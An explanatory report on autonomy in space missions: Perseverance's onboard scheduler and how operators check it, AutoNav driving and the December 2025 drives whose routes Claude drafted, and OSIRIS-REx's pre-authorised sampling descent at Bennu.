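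However, the 7.7% excludes the benefit Chien considers more valuable, which is that a rover with more charge left needs fewer sols just to recharge. It also excludes the nearly 800 metres of extra driving that Gaines credits to the planner in its first year, including up to 75 metres in a single drive. One drive before the 2023 conjunction went 70 metres further than predicted and freed a sol for other work.

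Chien, Francis and Gaines write in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026) that the rover's idle time has fallen "significantly". They and Parjan all worked on the system, so most of the evidence comes from people with an interest in its success. The longer drives and completed optional activities are still good evidence of a real gain, since fixed start times would have left some of that time unused, but the size of the gain is less certain.

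### What the rover may not decide

In July 2024 Perseverance drilled a sample from Cheyava Falls, a rock that may preserve traces of ancient microbial life. Chien lists it among the discoveries made with the planner in control. The planner scheduled the three-sol plan that included the drilling, but people chose the rock and decided to drill it.

The planner decides whether and when to run each activity in the file. It cannot add goals or choose new targets. Other software on the rover can select a rock to measure or steer around an obstacle, within its own limits.

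The planner can only start and stop sequences that people have written; it cannot operate a motor or an instrument directly. Other software can overrule it even on timing. It does not control contact windows, and it must send its sleep and wake requests through the same program that handles such commands from Earth. That program checks that the rover's sleep will not overlap a contact window. The rover's fault protection also monitors the planner's actions, as it guards against mistakes by human operators.

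The scheduler can still affect the science by deciding whether an activity runs. It works strictly by priority, so a one-hour observation can displace three lower-priority 20-minute observations, even if scientists would have preferred the three. Gaines, Chien and colleagues acknowledge that setting priorities is difficult because the scheduler may run under many different conditions during a sol. Operators can change the priorities in the next plan, but the rover may already have driven away from the target by the time they learn that it dropped an observation.

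## How operators check and reconstruct schedules the rover wrote

When operators approve a plan file for Perseverance, they do not know which of its possible schedules the rover will follow. Before the uplink, while they can still change the plan, they simulate what the Onboard Planner is likely to do with the file (outcome prediction). After the sol, they use telemetry to work out what the planner decided and why (reconstruction), which can help them improve later plans.

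### Running the rover's scheduler on Earth

The team uses two programs to predict how a sol will run. One is Copilot, a scheduler on the ground that works out when each activity is likely to run and produces the plan file. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) explains that Copilot has the same core algorithm as the scheduler on the rover. A computer on Earth could search far more thoroughly, but if it found a better schedule than the rover can write, the prediction would be less accurate. The team has used Copilot since the landing in February 2021, more than two years before the rover began scheduling for itself.

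The other program, SSIM, is a version of the rover's flight software that runs on ground computers. Engineers set it up with data from the rover's memory, then run the complete set of commands through it. Waldram reports that the team has filed far more incident reports about problems it caught on the ground, some of them using SSIM, than about problems on the rover.

Because Copilot uses the same algorithm as the rover, it will probably reproduce any flaw in that algorithm, and its prediction will match what the rover does even though both are wrong. A match therefore shows that the team knows what the rover will do, but not that the schedule is good. People reviewing the plan have to judge that, and the rover's fault protection has to catch anything dangerous they miss.

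### From many simulated sols to one

The developers first intended to simulate many possible sols for each plan and change any plan that could turn out badly. Hazelrig and colleagues call this simulating "the multiverse". Agrawal and colleagues mention a tool that displayed these simulations and showed how often each activity failed to run and how often activities swapped places. The team now simulates only the most likely sol, approves the plan, and deals with problems if they occur.

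The number of possible sols is enormous. Suppose a plan has 18 activities, about the average for one sol, and each can end early, on time or late. That gives

3^18 = 387,420,489

combinations. However, the team would need only a random sample. By the same reasoning as for Remote Agent's 3,000 trials, 300 realistic runs without a lost activity would suggest that the chance of losing one is below 1 in 100. Computing time would hardly be an obstacle, because the scheduler needs only seconds on the rover, and Agrawal and colleagues estimate that a typical laptop is several thousand times faster. People's time is scarcer, since someone would have to decide which bad outcomes justify a change while the rest of the team is trying to finish the plan.

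The engineers' main argument is that a sol can unfold in only a few substantially different ways. The team has time to prepare only one version of each day, so the rover cannot choose to drill when operators expected it to drive. Physical limits also determine much of the order. Most cameras work in daylight, three instruments share the mast, and the rover can't use the mast while it is placing an arm instrument on a rock. Heating needs, dependencies between activities and scientists' time windows rule out many of the remaining schedules. Hazelrig and colleagues conclude that one simulation generally shows how the day will go, even if some activities happen in a different order.

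They also point to other safeguards. Engineers write command sequences with possible conflicts in mind, the flight software chooses between commands that compete for the same part, and fault protection responds if something still goes wrong.

### What one simulation leaves unchecked

Even the most likely outcome for a sol can be improbable. If each of 18 activities independently had a 90% chance of going roughly as forecast, all 18 would do so on only 15% of sols (0.9^18 ≈ 0.15). One simulation is usually good enough because most deviations only shift a few start times, but operators cannot use it to estimate how often a particular activity will be lost.

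Combinations of small deviations are the hardest to foresee. Suppose a picture must start by 14:00. The rover could still take it on time if a drive ran 20 minutes late or a cold camera mast needed 15 extra minutes of heating, but might miss the deadline if both happened. Chien notes that a model of how much durations vary could warn operators about such cases.

Dealing with problems afterwards also depends on the rover getting another chance. It can film the sky for dust devils again the next day, but it may already have driven away from a rock it failed to measure. Fault protection protects the rover, not any particular observation. The engineers' reasons for simulating one sol are therefore stronger for the rover's safety than for observations it cannot repeat.

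### Finding out why an activity did not fit

When Copilot leaves out an activity that operators wanted, a program called CrossCheck identifies the limits that excluded it. Agrawal and colleagues show a case in which an activity's permitted start times did not overlap with the times allowed by its dependency on another activity. The following example illustrates such a case with invented times.

A picture may start between 13:00 and 13:30, but only after a drive has finished. The scheduler has placed the drive from 12:15 to 13:45 and left the picture out.

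1. CrossCheck reruns the scheduler with only part of the activity list, looking for the earliest point at which the picture no longer fits. It halves the range each time, so with 40 activities it needs about six runs. Here it finds that the picture stops fitting once the drive is in the schedule.
2. It compares the times that each kind of limit leaves open. The picture's own window allows 13:00 to 13:30, while the dependency allows only times after 13:45.
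3. It searches for the smallest set of limits with no time in common, first checking each limit alone, then every pair, then every group of three. Here, the start window and the dependency conflict.
4. The operator can let the picture start later or make the drive start earlier.

The developers never found a conflict in a realistic plan that needed more than three limits to explain it. But many activities contribute to an energy shortage, so for these CrossCheck lists the activities that have used the most energy by a given time. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, heating for the driving motors had used about 232 watt-hours and heating for the arm about 162. An operator who sees this might move the drive to a warmer hour.

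The developers tested CrossCheck weekly with science planners while building it. They report that users could usually tell from its notes what to change, although terms such as "valid intervals" confused people without a background in scheduling. They give no success rate, and the sessions took place before the rover landed. CrossCheck also takes the operators' limits and priorities as given. It can show that a drive displaced a picture, but scientists still have to decide which mattered more.

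### Reconstructing a decision from its inputs

Each time the rover rewrites its schedule, the scheduler goes through many intermediate steps. Sending all of them to Earth would use too much of the downlink, so the rover instead sends a file called PlanSummary, which Reich and Chien describe as a snapshot of the whole schedule. It contains the state of every activity and the conditions at the start and end, but leaves out most of the reasoning behind the schedule.

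Engineers use a tool called test_gen to recover the reasoning behind a schedule. It runs the rover's scheduling code on Earth, starting from the conditions recorded on the rover, and keeps a full record of each step. It also rebuilds the planner's forecasts of energy, peak power and the use of shared parts.

Engineers can reconstruct the rover's schedules because the scheduler is deterministic. It places activities by fixed rules, with no random choices, so the same code with the same inputs always produces the same schedule. Engineers need only the inputs from Mars to recompute everything else.

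Hazelrig and colleagues nevertheless describe the system as "non-deterministic". They are referring to the rover's whole day, which nobody can predict exactly because temperatures, battery charge and activity lengths depend on conditions on Mars. After the sol, those values are on record, so most of the uncertainty is gone.

Suppose the rover skips a film that operators expected at 14:10. The summary shows that the film never ran and lists the battery charge and the state of the other activities. The rerun might show that the scheduler rejected 14:10 because heating the mast would have drained the battery below its limit. The team could then allow the film to start later in the next plan, or find out why the charge was lower than forecast.

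A rerun is reliable only if its inputs are, as Remote Agent's team found when its two asteroid files did not match. Recomputing a schedule also would not reproduce a timing error between tasks, such as the deadlock that stopped Remote Agent. If a sensor gave a wrong temperature, the rerun would use the same value and reach the same decision.

### What the test campaign found

The main test campaign for the Onboard Planner began in October 2021. Engineers divided the planner's abilities into groups, such as heating or waking and sleeping, and wrote a set of test cases, called a verification activity, for each group.

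| Result reported by Reich and Chien | Number |
|---|---|
| Verification activities completed | 35 |
| Test cases completed | 182 |
| Problems found in testing | 59 |
| Anomalies found in flight | 6 |

Most tests examined one ability at a time. In an example from Parjan and Gaines, one activity could run only if an earlier one had succeeded, and an engineer sent a command that made the earlier one fail. The planner dropped the dependent activity and still ran the ones after it, as intended. Engineers checked each test's output for anything they could not explain. They either corrected the software or worked around the problem, for example with a new flight rule, so not all of the 59 problems led to repairs.

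The team also converted plans the rover had already carried out into plan files and ran them with the planner in control. Reich and Chien write that these real plans replaced formal Monte Carlo testing, in which engineers run many simulations with randomly varied conditions. They add that such testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

Real plans contain difficulties that a tester inventing plans might not think of. But a few hundred sols include few rare events, and the rover had operated on a fixed timetable during those sols, so each simulation had to supply the conditions that would have followed if the planner had moved an activity to another hour. The team dropped both Monte Carlo testing and the simulation of many sols for each new plan, either of which might have shown unusual combinations before they occurred on Mars.

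The number of in-flight anomalies depends on what people count. Gaines counted five in the first year, including only those that involved flaws in the planner's flight software. Waldram counted 25 by March 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission since October 2023, because he included everything new, such as ground tools and procedures. Six of his 25 involved activities that failed. He attributes one and a half of these to the flight software, three and a half to heating data and one to a ground process, apparently splitting one incident between two causes.

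Most of the failed activities therefore had causes outside the scheduler. The heating data come from new scripts whose output people have to check by hand, a step Waldram describes as prone to error. A wrong value in these data could cause errors in the simulation as well as on the rover.

### From half an hour of control to a full sol

The planner first controlled Perseverance in three trials between May and July 2023. Waldram describes how each gave it more to do:

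1. For about 30 minutes, the planner ran dummy activities that moved no part of the rover. It started some early or late and stopped others that ran too long, and the team practised switching the plan off.
2. The second trial added contact windows, sleeping, waking and heating, still with dummy activities.
3. In the third, the planner controlled the rover for an entire sol of real science and engineering work.

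Engineers wrote these plans well in advance, so the trials tested the software but not whether the team could use it in a normal shift. The team rehearsed normal shifts in August 2023 with a nearly identical rover on Earth, using the results of one sol to plan the next. It fully met all but one of its objectives. It only partly met the objective for heating that continued during the switch from one plan to another.

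Staff also took a course of seven sessions, including one on anomalies. Hazelrig and colleagues recommend teaching operators how the planner behaves, even where it seems to behave poorly. For example, nine times out of ten an activity starts as early as its limits allow, though an experienced operator might expect the rover to wait for a warmer hour to reduce heating. For about the first six months, a specialist called the Onboard Planner Chair joined each shift to explain the planner's behaviour and reconstruct what the rover had done. Other engineers then took over this work.

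The mission never enabled some features the developers had built, including switch groups, which list alternative versions of an activity. Waldram explains that the benefit of these features did not justify the effort of testing them and preparing the team to use them.

### Written reasons for going back

Before the change, the engineers rated the planner as riskier than fixed sequences, which had decades of use behind them. They wrote down what might make them return to the old method:

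- **Long shifts:** a 10-hour shift would be acceptable on the first day, but the team would reconsider if several single-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours.
- **Too many workarounds:** staff would multiply the complexity of each workaround by how long it would last, then add up the results for each role and for the whole shift.
- **Gaps in checking:** a fault in SSIM might leave some commands without proper validation.
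- **Strange heating:** the team would probably go back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly".

Most of these criteria concern the people and tools on Earth. The list sets no limit on how many activities the rover may lose, and the item on heating leaves the decision to the engineers. A return would take effect only with a later uplink, too late to help the sol in progress.

No anomaly has led the team to return to fixed sequences. According to Waldram, the team has done so only for the 2023 solar conjunction and a flight software update. Hazelrig and colleagues add that the rover still needs fixed sequences for planning in safe mode. The engineers now rate the planner and fixed sequences as equally risky.

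### Three power models and some hidden margins

In March 2025 the mission was still using three inconsistent models of the rover's power. The model used for planning forecasts a lower battery charge than the rover usually has. Operators get around this by marking some activities as optional. The planning tool does not count these against the forecast energy, and the rover nearly always runs them.

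Hazelrig and colleagues describe this practice under the heading "Lie". It works as long as the forecast errs in the same direction. But the rover's generator produces less power every year, and without an agreed model, operators can't be sure how much of the hidden energy will remain.

The planner has also dropped activities needlessly. If an activity needs heating and may start only within a short period, a few extra minutes of heating can delay it past its latest allowed start, even if the rover has hours to spare. The planning software now adds a helper activity when such an activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility. Chien explains that the helper wakes the rover and begins heating 20 minutes earlier, which uses energy. This brings back some of the padding that the planner was meant to remove.

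To work around limits in the existing hardware and software, engineers handled heating in ways that reduced its margins, sometimes below zero. The planning tools do not show operators these reductions, so the rover occasionally seems not to "obey the laws of physics", as Hazelrig and colleagues put it.

Experienced staff find such failures harder to deal with than the ones they knew before. A simple command error is usually quick to recognise and correct, but when a schedule goes wrong, there may be no obvious cause or remedy. "That sense of helplessness is only tolerated by the weight of benefit," Hazelrig and colleagues write. Their admission is more credible because they helped build the system and present it as a success.

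### Calibrated trust or growing reliance?

By December 2025 the planner had carried out more than 400 plans, according to Chien. He had argued earlier that the operators' trust was validated because there were few anomalies and none caused a return to fixed sequences. Whether they did validate it depends on how well that trust matched the planner's actual abilities.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a system's actual competence for the authority it has. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its competence justifies. People who trust a system too much use it where it is unsuitable, while those who trust it too little give up benefits it could safely provide.

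Continued use of the planner doesn't show whether operators' trust in it is calibrated or excessive, because they would keep using it in either case. They might also keep using it without trusting it. Hobbs and colleagues cite research in which people with heavy workloads relied on automation they did not trust. The helplessness on Perseverance suggests that some operators accept the planner mainly because it saves energy and time.

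Operators seem to adjust their trust in the planner to how reliable it is in each situation. Experience with the rover has taught them to give the planner extra time where it tends to drop heated activities, and to add optional work where the energy forecast is too low. It is harder to see how they could adjust their trust for heating margins that their tools do not show.

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who built or introduced the planner, and they did not measure trust. Chan and colleagues interviewed operators about trust in 2021, before the planner took control. Researchers could measure calibration by asking operators, before each uplink, how likely each activity is to run. If the operators are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the activities they rate at 90% should run. Operators would have to estimate these probabilities from experience, because a single simulation of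 the most likely sol cannot supply them.

Hobbs and colleagues also propose nine levels of trust readiness. At level 7, an operator finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable in real operations. Level 8 requires the same in conditions known to cause errors. Perseverance's operators clearly accept the planner in daily use, but the accounts of unexplained heating and unfamiliar failures make it doubtful that they understand it well enough for level 8.

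## AI-planned rover drives of December 2025

Perseverance's Onboard Planner decides when a drive starts, but people on Earth normally choose the route. For two drives in December 2025, an AI model on Earth, Anthropic's Claude, drafted the route instead. It proposed the waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first drives on another world planned by AI.

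### From orbital images to rover commands

The engineers who plan routes, known as rover planners or drivers, usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. For the December drives, JPL and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe the following steps:

1. Engineers collected data and lessons from years of rover driving and gave them to Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
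2. Claude analysed pictures from HiRISE, a camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, together with data on the slope of the ground.
3. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples.
4. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path, then checked its own waypoints and revised them.
5. It wrote the route as commands in Rover Markup Language, which NASA developed for the Spirit and Opportunity rovers.
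6. Engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 telemetry variables.
7. Rover drivers reviewed the route and made small changes.
8. The team sent the commands, and Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

If Claude kept to ten-metre segments throughout, the longer route had about 25 of them, compared with three if the waypoints had been 100 metres apart. Closely spaced waypoints leave the rover less room to choose its own path, so their placement matters more.

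The two accounts differ on how much people contributed. JPL writes that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", using the same imagery and data that those planners use. Anthropic says Claude had not seen the pictures from the rover's cameras. These pictures showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic's account is more specific, and the company has little reason to invent a gap in what its model knew. JPL's wording fits Claude's draft better than the route the rover received.

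Anthropic also reports that the engineers estimate using Claude this way will halve route-planning time. JPL's announcement does not include this figure, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic does not say whether the estimate includes the time spent preparing material for Claude and reviewing the result. Route planning is only one part of a planning shift, so halving the time it takes would shorten the shift only if other work had to wait for the route.

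### Who drove the rover?

Claude had finished its work before the commands left Earth, and people could approve, change or discard its route until the uplink. Headlines such as BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence just drove NASA's robotic rover on Mars* and Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* wrongly suggest that Claude was steering.

Once the rover was moving, its onboard navigation software, AutoNav, chose the path between waypoints, and nobody on Earth could confirm those choices in time. Anthropic gives the distance to Mars as 362 million kilometres, which a signal crosses in about 20 minutes. On 10 December the rover drove 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 98 metres an hour. At that speed, it would have travelled about 66 metres between taking a picture and receiving even an instant reply from Earth. AutoNav looks only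 up to 15 metres ahead, according to Landymore (2025) in *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*, so the reply would have come too late.

### How AutoNav chooses a path

AutoNav repeats a short cycle for as long as the drive lasts:

1. The navigation cameras take pairs of pictures while the rover rolls.
2. The software calculates distances from the differences between the two pictures in a pair and builds a 3D map of the ground ahead.
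3. It looks for hazards on the map, such as large rocks, and also takes account of keep-out zones, areas that rover drivers have told the rover to avoid.
4. It compares possible paths towards the next waypoint and selects one that avoids the hazards and the zones.
5. As the rover moves, the software tracks features from picture to picture to measure how far it has really travelled and how much its wheels have slipped. This technique is called visual odometry.

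Perseverance has a second computer for processing pictures, so it can work out its path without stopping. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), the rover measures 600,000 points with each look, compared with 20 for Sojourner, NASA's first Mars rover.

An animation in JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* shows AutoNav steering around a 35-centimetre rock during a drive in July 2023. A planner working only from orbital images could easily miss such a rock, which would be less than two pixels across even at HiRISE's best resolution of 25 centimetres per pixel.

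When AutoNav cannot find a safe path, the rover stops and the team has to plan another drive. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened repeatedly from March 2024. The ground was too complex for the software's cautious settings, so for two months people planned each drive only as far as they could safely see. Those 35 drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for drives with AutoNav.

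The team can adjust AutoNav's limits between drives, so rover drivers can decide how much risk it may take even though they cannot approve each turn. According to *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026), the team raised the permitted tilt to 24 degrees and reduced the required clearance under the rover's belly to 20 centimetres after running thousands of simulations.

### What "90% autonomous" includes

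By 11 October 2026 Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, the longest distance any vehicle has covered on another world. JPL reports that the rover used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90% of that distance. The rover could choose its own way around hazards for a smaller share. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the distance by driving mode up to 11 December 2025, the day after the second drive that Claude planned.

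| Driving mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Maps the ground ahead and steers around hazards and keep-out zones | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Maps the ground ahead and stops if a hazard is in the way | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth, whatever its map shows | 23.4% |

The 90% figure also counts unguarded driving in which the rover mapped the ground but followed a path people had already fixed. Verma and colleagues give enough detail to separate out this driving for the period up to September 2024, when it made up 15.3% of the total distance and brought the three modes together to 91%. Three-quarters is therefore the better figure for how much of the distance AutoNav could steer.

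### What the review could catch

The simulation could reveal commands that the rover's software would reject, or a route that took the rover too close to a known hazard. The 500,000 variables describe the simulated rover in great detail, but they are not independent checks of the route. A rock missing from the terrain data would also be missing from the simulation, and the rover would appear to drive safely over the spot.

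The rover drivers also had ground-level pictures, and the change they made at the sand ripples shows how useful these were. But such pictures show less detail with distance, and rocks and ridges hide the ground behind them. For the far part of a 246-metre route, reviewers probably relied largely on the same orbital images as Claude.

Some dangers are hard to recognise in any picture. In autumn 2024 Perseverance began to climb a slope called Summerland Trail, which the team had expected to be easy. It was only moderately steep and looked like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the soil was much looser, and Maimone and colleagues report that many drives ended early because the wheels slipped too much. Verma and colleagues describe an earlier stretch where rocks that barely showed above the surface jammed the steering because most of each rock was buried.

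Ground with few visible features can also cause trouble. Late in 2024 the rover crossed 75 metres with so few features that visual odometry kept failing. That stretch accounts for 42% of all such failures up to December 2025. A route planner looking for a path without rocks might have chosen it. After two drives had stopped early, the drivers switched off the usual protection against these failures and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. The rover is designed to be able to free itself after turning its wheels for that distance without making progress.

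People misjudged Summerland Trail without any help from a language model, so human reviewers will not necessarily catch a flawed route that looks plausible. Such mistakes may be more likely when reviewing a finished route than when drawing one, because a driver has to look for alternatives to draw a route but can approve one without doing so. The small number of changes in December could mean that Claude's routes were good or that the reviewers accepted them too readily. JPL could test this by inserting known flaws into some routes and counting how many the reviewers find.

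### Two successful drives

The December drives show that Claude could turn orbital images into usable commands when engineers supplied the right background material, and that experienced drivers found the commands good enough to send. Two successful drives are almost no evidence of how often the method would fail, because a method that failed on half of all drives would still succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time.

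AutoNav also makes it harder to judge Claude's contribution. If a waypoint led the rover towards a rock, AutoNav could steer around it and the drive would still count as a success. JPL published a map of the planned and actual routes on 10 December, but neither JPL nor Anthropic reports how much they differed or how often AutoNav had to avoid something.

They also do not explain how the team chose these two drives, or whether Claude drafted other routes that the team rejected. The drives, at 210 and 246 metres, were long but not exceptional. Perseverance had covered 412 metres in one sol that June, and by August it had driven more than 219 metres in a single sol 37 times.

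A comparison with human drivers would be more informative. JPL could give Claude and several drivers the same images from before past drives, including those on Summerland Trail, and have reviewers judge the routes without knowing who drew them. The rover's records would show where some of those routes would have run into trouble. The test would not use any of the rover's time on Mars. It could include the difficult ground of 2024, where AutoNav often found no path and better waypoints might have helped most.

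### Route planning since the demonstration

AI route planning had apparently not become routine by October 2026. That month Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, wrote that the team was "exploring" using generative models to propose how to steer AutoNav along the many legs of a long route. In JPL's description of normal driving from the same day, rover planners on Earth still select the waypoints.

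The team has also moved the job of correcting the rover's position estimate from Earth to the rover. Small errors in this estimate add up over a long drive. Because keep-out zones are places on a map, an error of ten metres shifts every zone by ten metres. Software called Global Localization corrects the estimate by comparing pictures from the rover with an orbital map stored on board.

Perseverance completed the whole process on 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive. The software runs on a fast commercial processor that was installed to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter and has no special protection against radiation. Some of its memory has become unreliable, so the rover calculates its position more than once and accepts the answer only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. Maimone and colleagues report that the first attempt that day failed because of a memory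 error, but the next two gave identical results, so the rover could accept its new position without help from Earth. The team hopes this will allow drives of a kilometre or more under a single plan.

### Twenty-six kilometres in the desert

Future rovers may have to cover such distances much faster. JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026) describes tests of ERNEST, a four-wheeled prototype 1.2 metres long. In March it covered about 26 kilometres of the Colorado Desert in California in 37 hours of driving over seven days. Its top speed was about 1 kilometre an hour, roughly ten times as fast as Perseverance can navigate. The team also drove it at dusk, at dawn and at night, because a rover near the Moon's poles would have to cope with long shadows.

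Engineers trained ERNEST to lift its wheels over obstacles using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The trials took place in a simulator based on measurements from the real rover, sometimes running thousands of simulated hours in a weekend. ERNEST then climbed over sand ripples, rubble and steps on its own at a JPL test site. In June the team was only starting to combine this skill with long-range navigation, so that the rover could decide whether to climb over an obstacle or go around it.

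JPL says the desert drive needed "minimal intervention" but does not report how often engineers intervened, or why. The engineers were following the rover on foot or were nearby and could help immediately, so the test does not show how ERNEST would perform alone.

How much that matters depends on where such a rover goes. At 1 kilometre an hour, it would travel between 1 and 4 metres during the 4 to 14 seconds that NASA expects for a round trip to its Artemis Moon missions. An operator with a continuous link could often still stop it before an obstacle. On Mars, at the planet's average distance from Earth, the same rover would travel more than 400 metres before receiving a reply, even if Earth answered immediately.

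## Asteroid sampling: decisions authorised before the descent

On 20 October 2020, NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft had to touch the asteroid Bennu for a few seconds, collect at least 60 grams of rock and dust, and leave before anyone on Earth could react. Near the end of its descent, it could not stop and wait for people on Earth to make a new plan, as the Perseverance rover does when its navigation software finds no safe path. Its operators therefore decided beforehand what it should do if it was heading for a boulder, and how much risk to accept.

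### Commands first, then a "GO"

Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres wide, was 334 million kilometres from Earth on the day of the descent, so a signal took about 18.5 minutes each way. According to the OSIRIS-REx mission's *OSIRIS-REx Begins its Countdown to TAG* (2020), the team would send all the commands for the descent and then a separate "GO" command to start it, which was the last planned approval.

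Until then, the spacecraft had been steered around Bennu with frequent updates from Earth. *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG*, by Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues, describes the usual cycle. The spacecraft sent its latest pictures, navigators had about eight hours to calculate its position and adjust the next manoeuvre, and controllers tested the new commands and sent them the following day. About 36 hours passed between the last picture and the manoeuvre. Bennu's gravity is so weak that even the pressure of sunlight noticeably changes a spacecraft's path in that time.

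The team also decided what the spacecraft should do if an update failed to arrive. Depending on the manoeuvre, it would carry out an earlier version of the manoeuvre, skip it, or enter safe mode and fly towards the Sun, away from Bennu. Because the last response could delay the mission by up to eight weeks, the team reserved it for cases in which both of the others might lead to a collision, and the spacecraft never had to use it.

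### One descent on two clocks

The table combines the countdown in the OSIRIS-REx mission's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020) with the predicted contact time in Spaceflight Now's *After four-year journey, NASA spacecraft ready to touch an asteroid* (2020). All times are planned times, p.m. US Eastern. The last column shows the latest time a command could leave Earth and still reach the spacecraft before the event.

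| Event | Happens at Bennu | Signal reaches Earth | Latest time to send a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft leaves its orbit | 1:32:30 | 1:51 | 1:14 |
| Navigation pictures begin | 2:57:30 | 3:16 | 2:39 |
| Spacecraft turns to its final orientation | 5:10:30 | 5:29 | 4:52 |
| "Checkpoint" burn sends it down towards the surface | 5:31:30 | 5:50 | 5:13 |
| "Matchpoint" burn slows the descent | 5:42:30 | 6:01 | 5:24 |
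| Last hazard check, 5 metres up | 5:52:30 | 6:11 | 5:34 |
| Contact | 5:53:30 | 6:12 | 5:35 |

A command to abandon the attempt had to leave Earth by 5:35 to arrive before contact. The newest telemetry on Earth then would have left the spacecraft at 5:16:30, so it could show the turn to the final orientation but not the two later burns. News of the Checkpoint burn would arrive at 5:50, and even an instant reply would reach Bennu 15 minutes after contact.

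Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues explain in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu* that the spacecraft would miss the asteroid if the Checkpoint burn did not happen, which gave the team some protection. The spacecraft was on course for the surface only after Checkpoint, when it was too late for Earth to respond to anything new.

The team received confirmation of contact at 6:08 p.m., according to NASA's *OSIRIS-REx Tags Asteroid Bennu Videos*. This was four minutes earlier than the published plan, so a command had to leave Earth by about 5:31 p.m. to reach the spacecraft before contact.

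### Steering by rocks and craters

The designers had planned to guide the spacecraft with a laser that measured its distance from the surface, and to touch down within 25 metres of a chosen point. But Bennu was much rockier than they had expected, and its largest clear patches were no more than 8 metres in radius. The laser could not directly measure the spacecraft's sideways drift, so the team switched to a backup system, Natural Feature Tracking, which compares pictures of the surface with a stored catalogue of landmarks.

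It works as follows:

1. Before the descent, people build three-dimensional models of selected rocks, craters and other features. The team used pictures from flights as low as 250 metres and refined its maps after a rehearsal in August 2020.
2. During the descent, the spacecraft photographs the surface. For each catalogued feature in view, the software draws an image of how it should look from the spacecraft's estimated position.
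3. It finds the place in the photograph that best matches the drawing. The distance between the expected and actual places shows how far the position estimate is off.
4. A Kalman filter combines these measurements with a forecast of the spacecraft's motion, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. The result is a new estimate of position and velocity.
5. The software uses this estimate to adjust the Checkpoint and Matchpoint burns. After the burns, it continues to predict where and when the spacecraft will touch the surface.

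In Berry and colleagues' simulations for the chosen site, a crater area called Nightingale, the spacecraft could arrive at Checkpoint about 50 metres ahead of or behind its planned position. Feature tracking was expected to measure its position there to within 2.1 metres in each direction, and the corrected burns would bring it down within about 8 metres of the target. These figures are limits at three standard deviations, which an error in one direction exceeds only about three times in 1,000.

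The catalogue took a lot of work. The spacecraft's processor could not run feature tracking and the laser at the same time, so the last part of the descent required models detailed to about a millimetre. Getzandanner and colleagues recommend that future missions combine feature tracking with laser measurements.

### Predicting whether the ground is safe

A landing error of 8 metres was still too large for a patch about 8 metres in radius with boulders around it. Engineers therefore added a hazard map and a rule for when to abandon the attempt, a manoeuvre the mission called a wave-off. The spacecraft could tip by up to 25 degrees during contact, so the map also marked places where it might tip onto a nearby boulder.

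At 5 metres above the surface, the software predicted the contact point and the uncertainty around it, then calculated

P(unsafe) = ∬ f(x, y) dx dy, taken over the hazardous ground

Here f(x, y) is the probability density of touching the surface at each point. If 3% of the predicted probability lay over hazardous ground, the probability of unsafe contact was 3%. If this probability exceeded a threshold set by the team, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters early and climb away. Otherwise it would continue its descent for the last 50 seconds or so.

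The spacecraft was authorised to make only one choice, using a map and a threshold that people had approved. The software could not identify a danger that the map left out. In their analysis, Berry and colleagues mapped only the dangers of tipping over and of hitting something while backing away. They planned to add rocks that might damage the collector, and warned that doing so could lower the chance of success.

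### How cautious should the spacecraft be?

The mission required the total chance of unsafe contact to stay below 1%. To compare possible sites, Berry and colleagues chose thresholds that would keep it at 0.5%, leaving some margin, and calculated

P(success) = 1 − P(wave-off) − P(unsafe contact)

Shortly before the descent, officials put the chance of a wave-off at about 6%, Spaceflight Now reported. If the 0.5% still applied, the chance of safe contact was about 93.5%. The chance of collecting enough material also depended on what lay under the collector.

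A simplified example shows the effect of changing the threshold. Suppose the safe area is a circle 8 metres in radius and everything outside it is hazardous. The spacecraft aims at the centre with a landing error of 8.12 metres at three standard deviations, the figure Berry and colleagues give for Nightingale. At the last check, it can predict its contact point to within 1.27 metres, their planning figure. The results below assume that errors are normally distributed and equally likely in every direction.

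| Highest risk the spacecraft may accept at the last check | Margin it must keep from the edge | Chance of a wave-off | Chance of a needless wave-off | Chance of unsafe contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 0% | 0% | 1 in 80 |
| 5% | 0.70 m | 2.6% | 1.4% | about 1 in 4,000 |
| 1% | 0.98 m | 3.5% | 2.2% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.31 m | 4.7% | 3.4% | about 1 in 200,000 |

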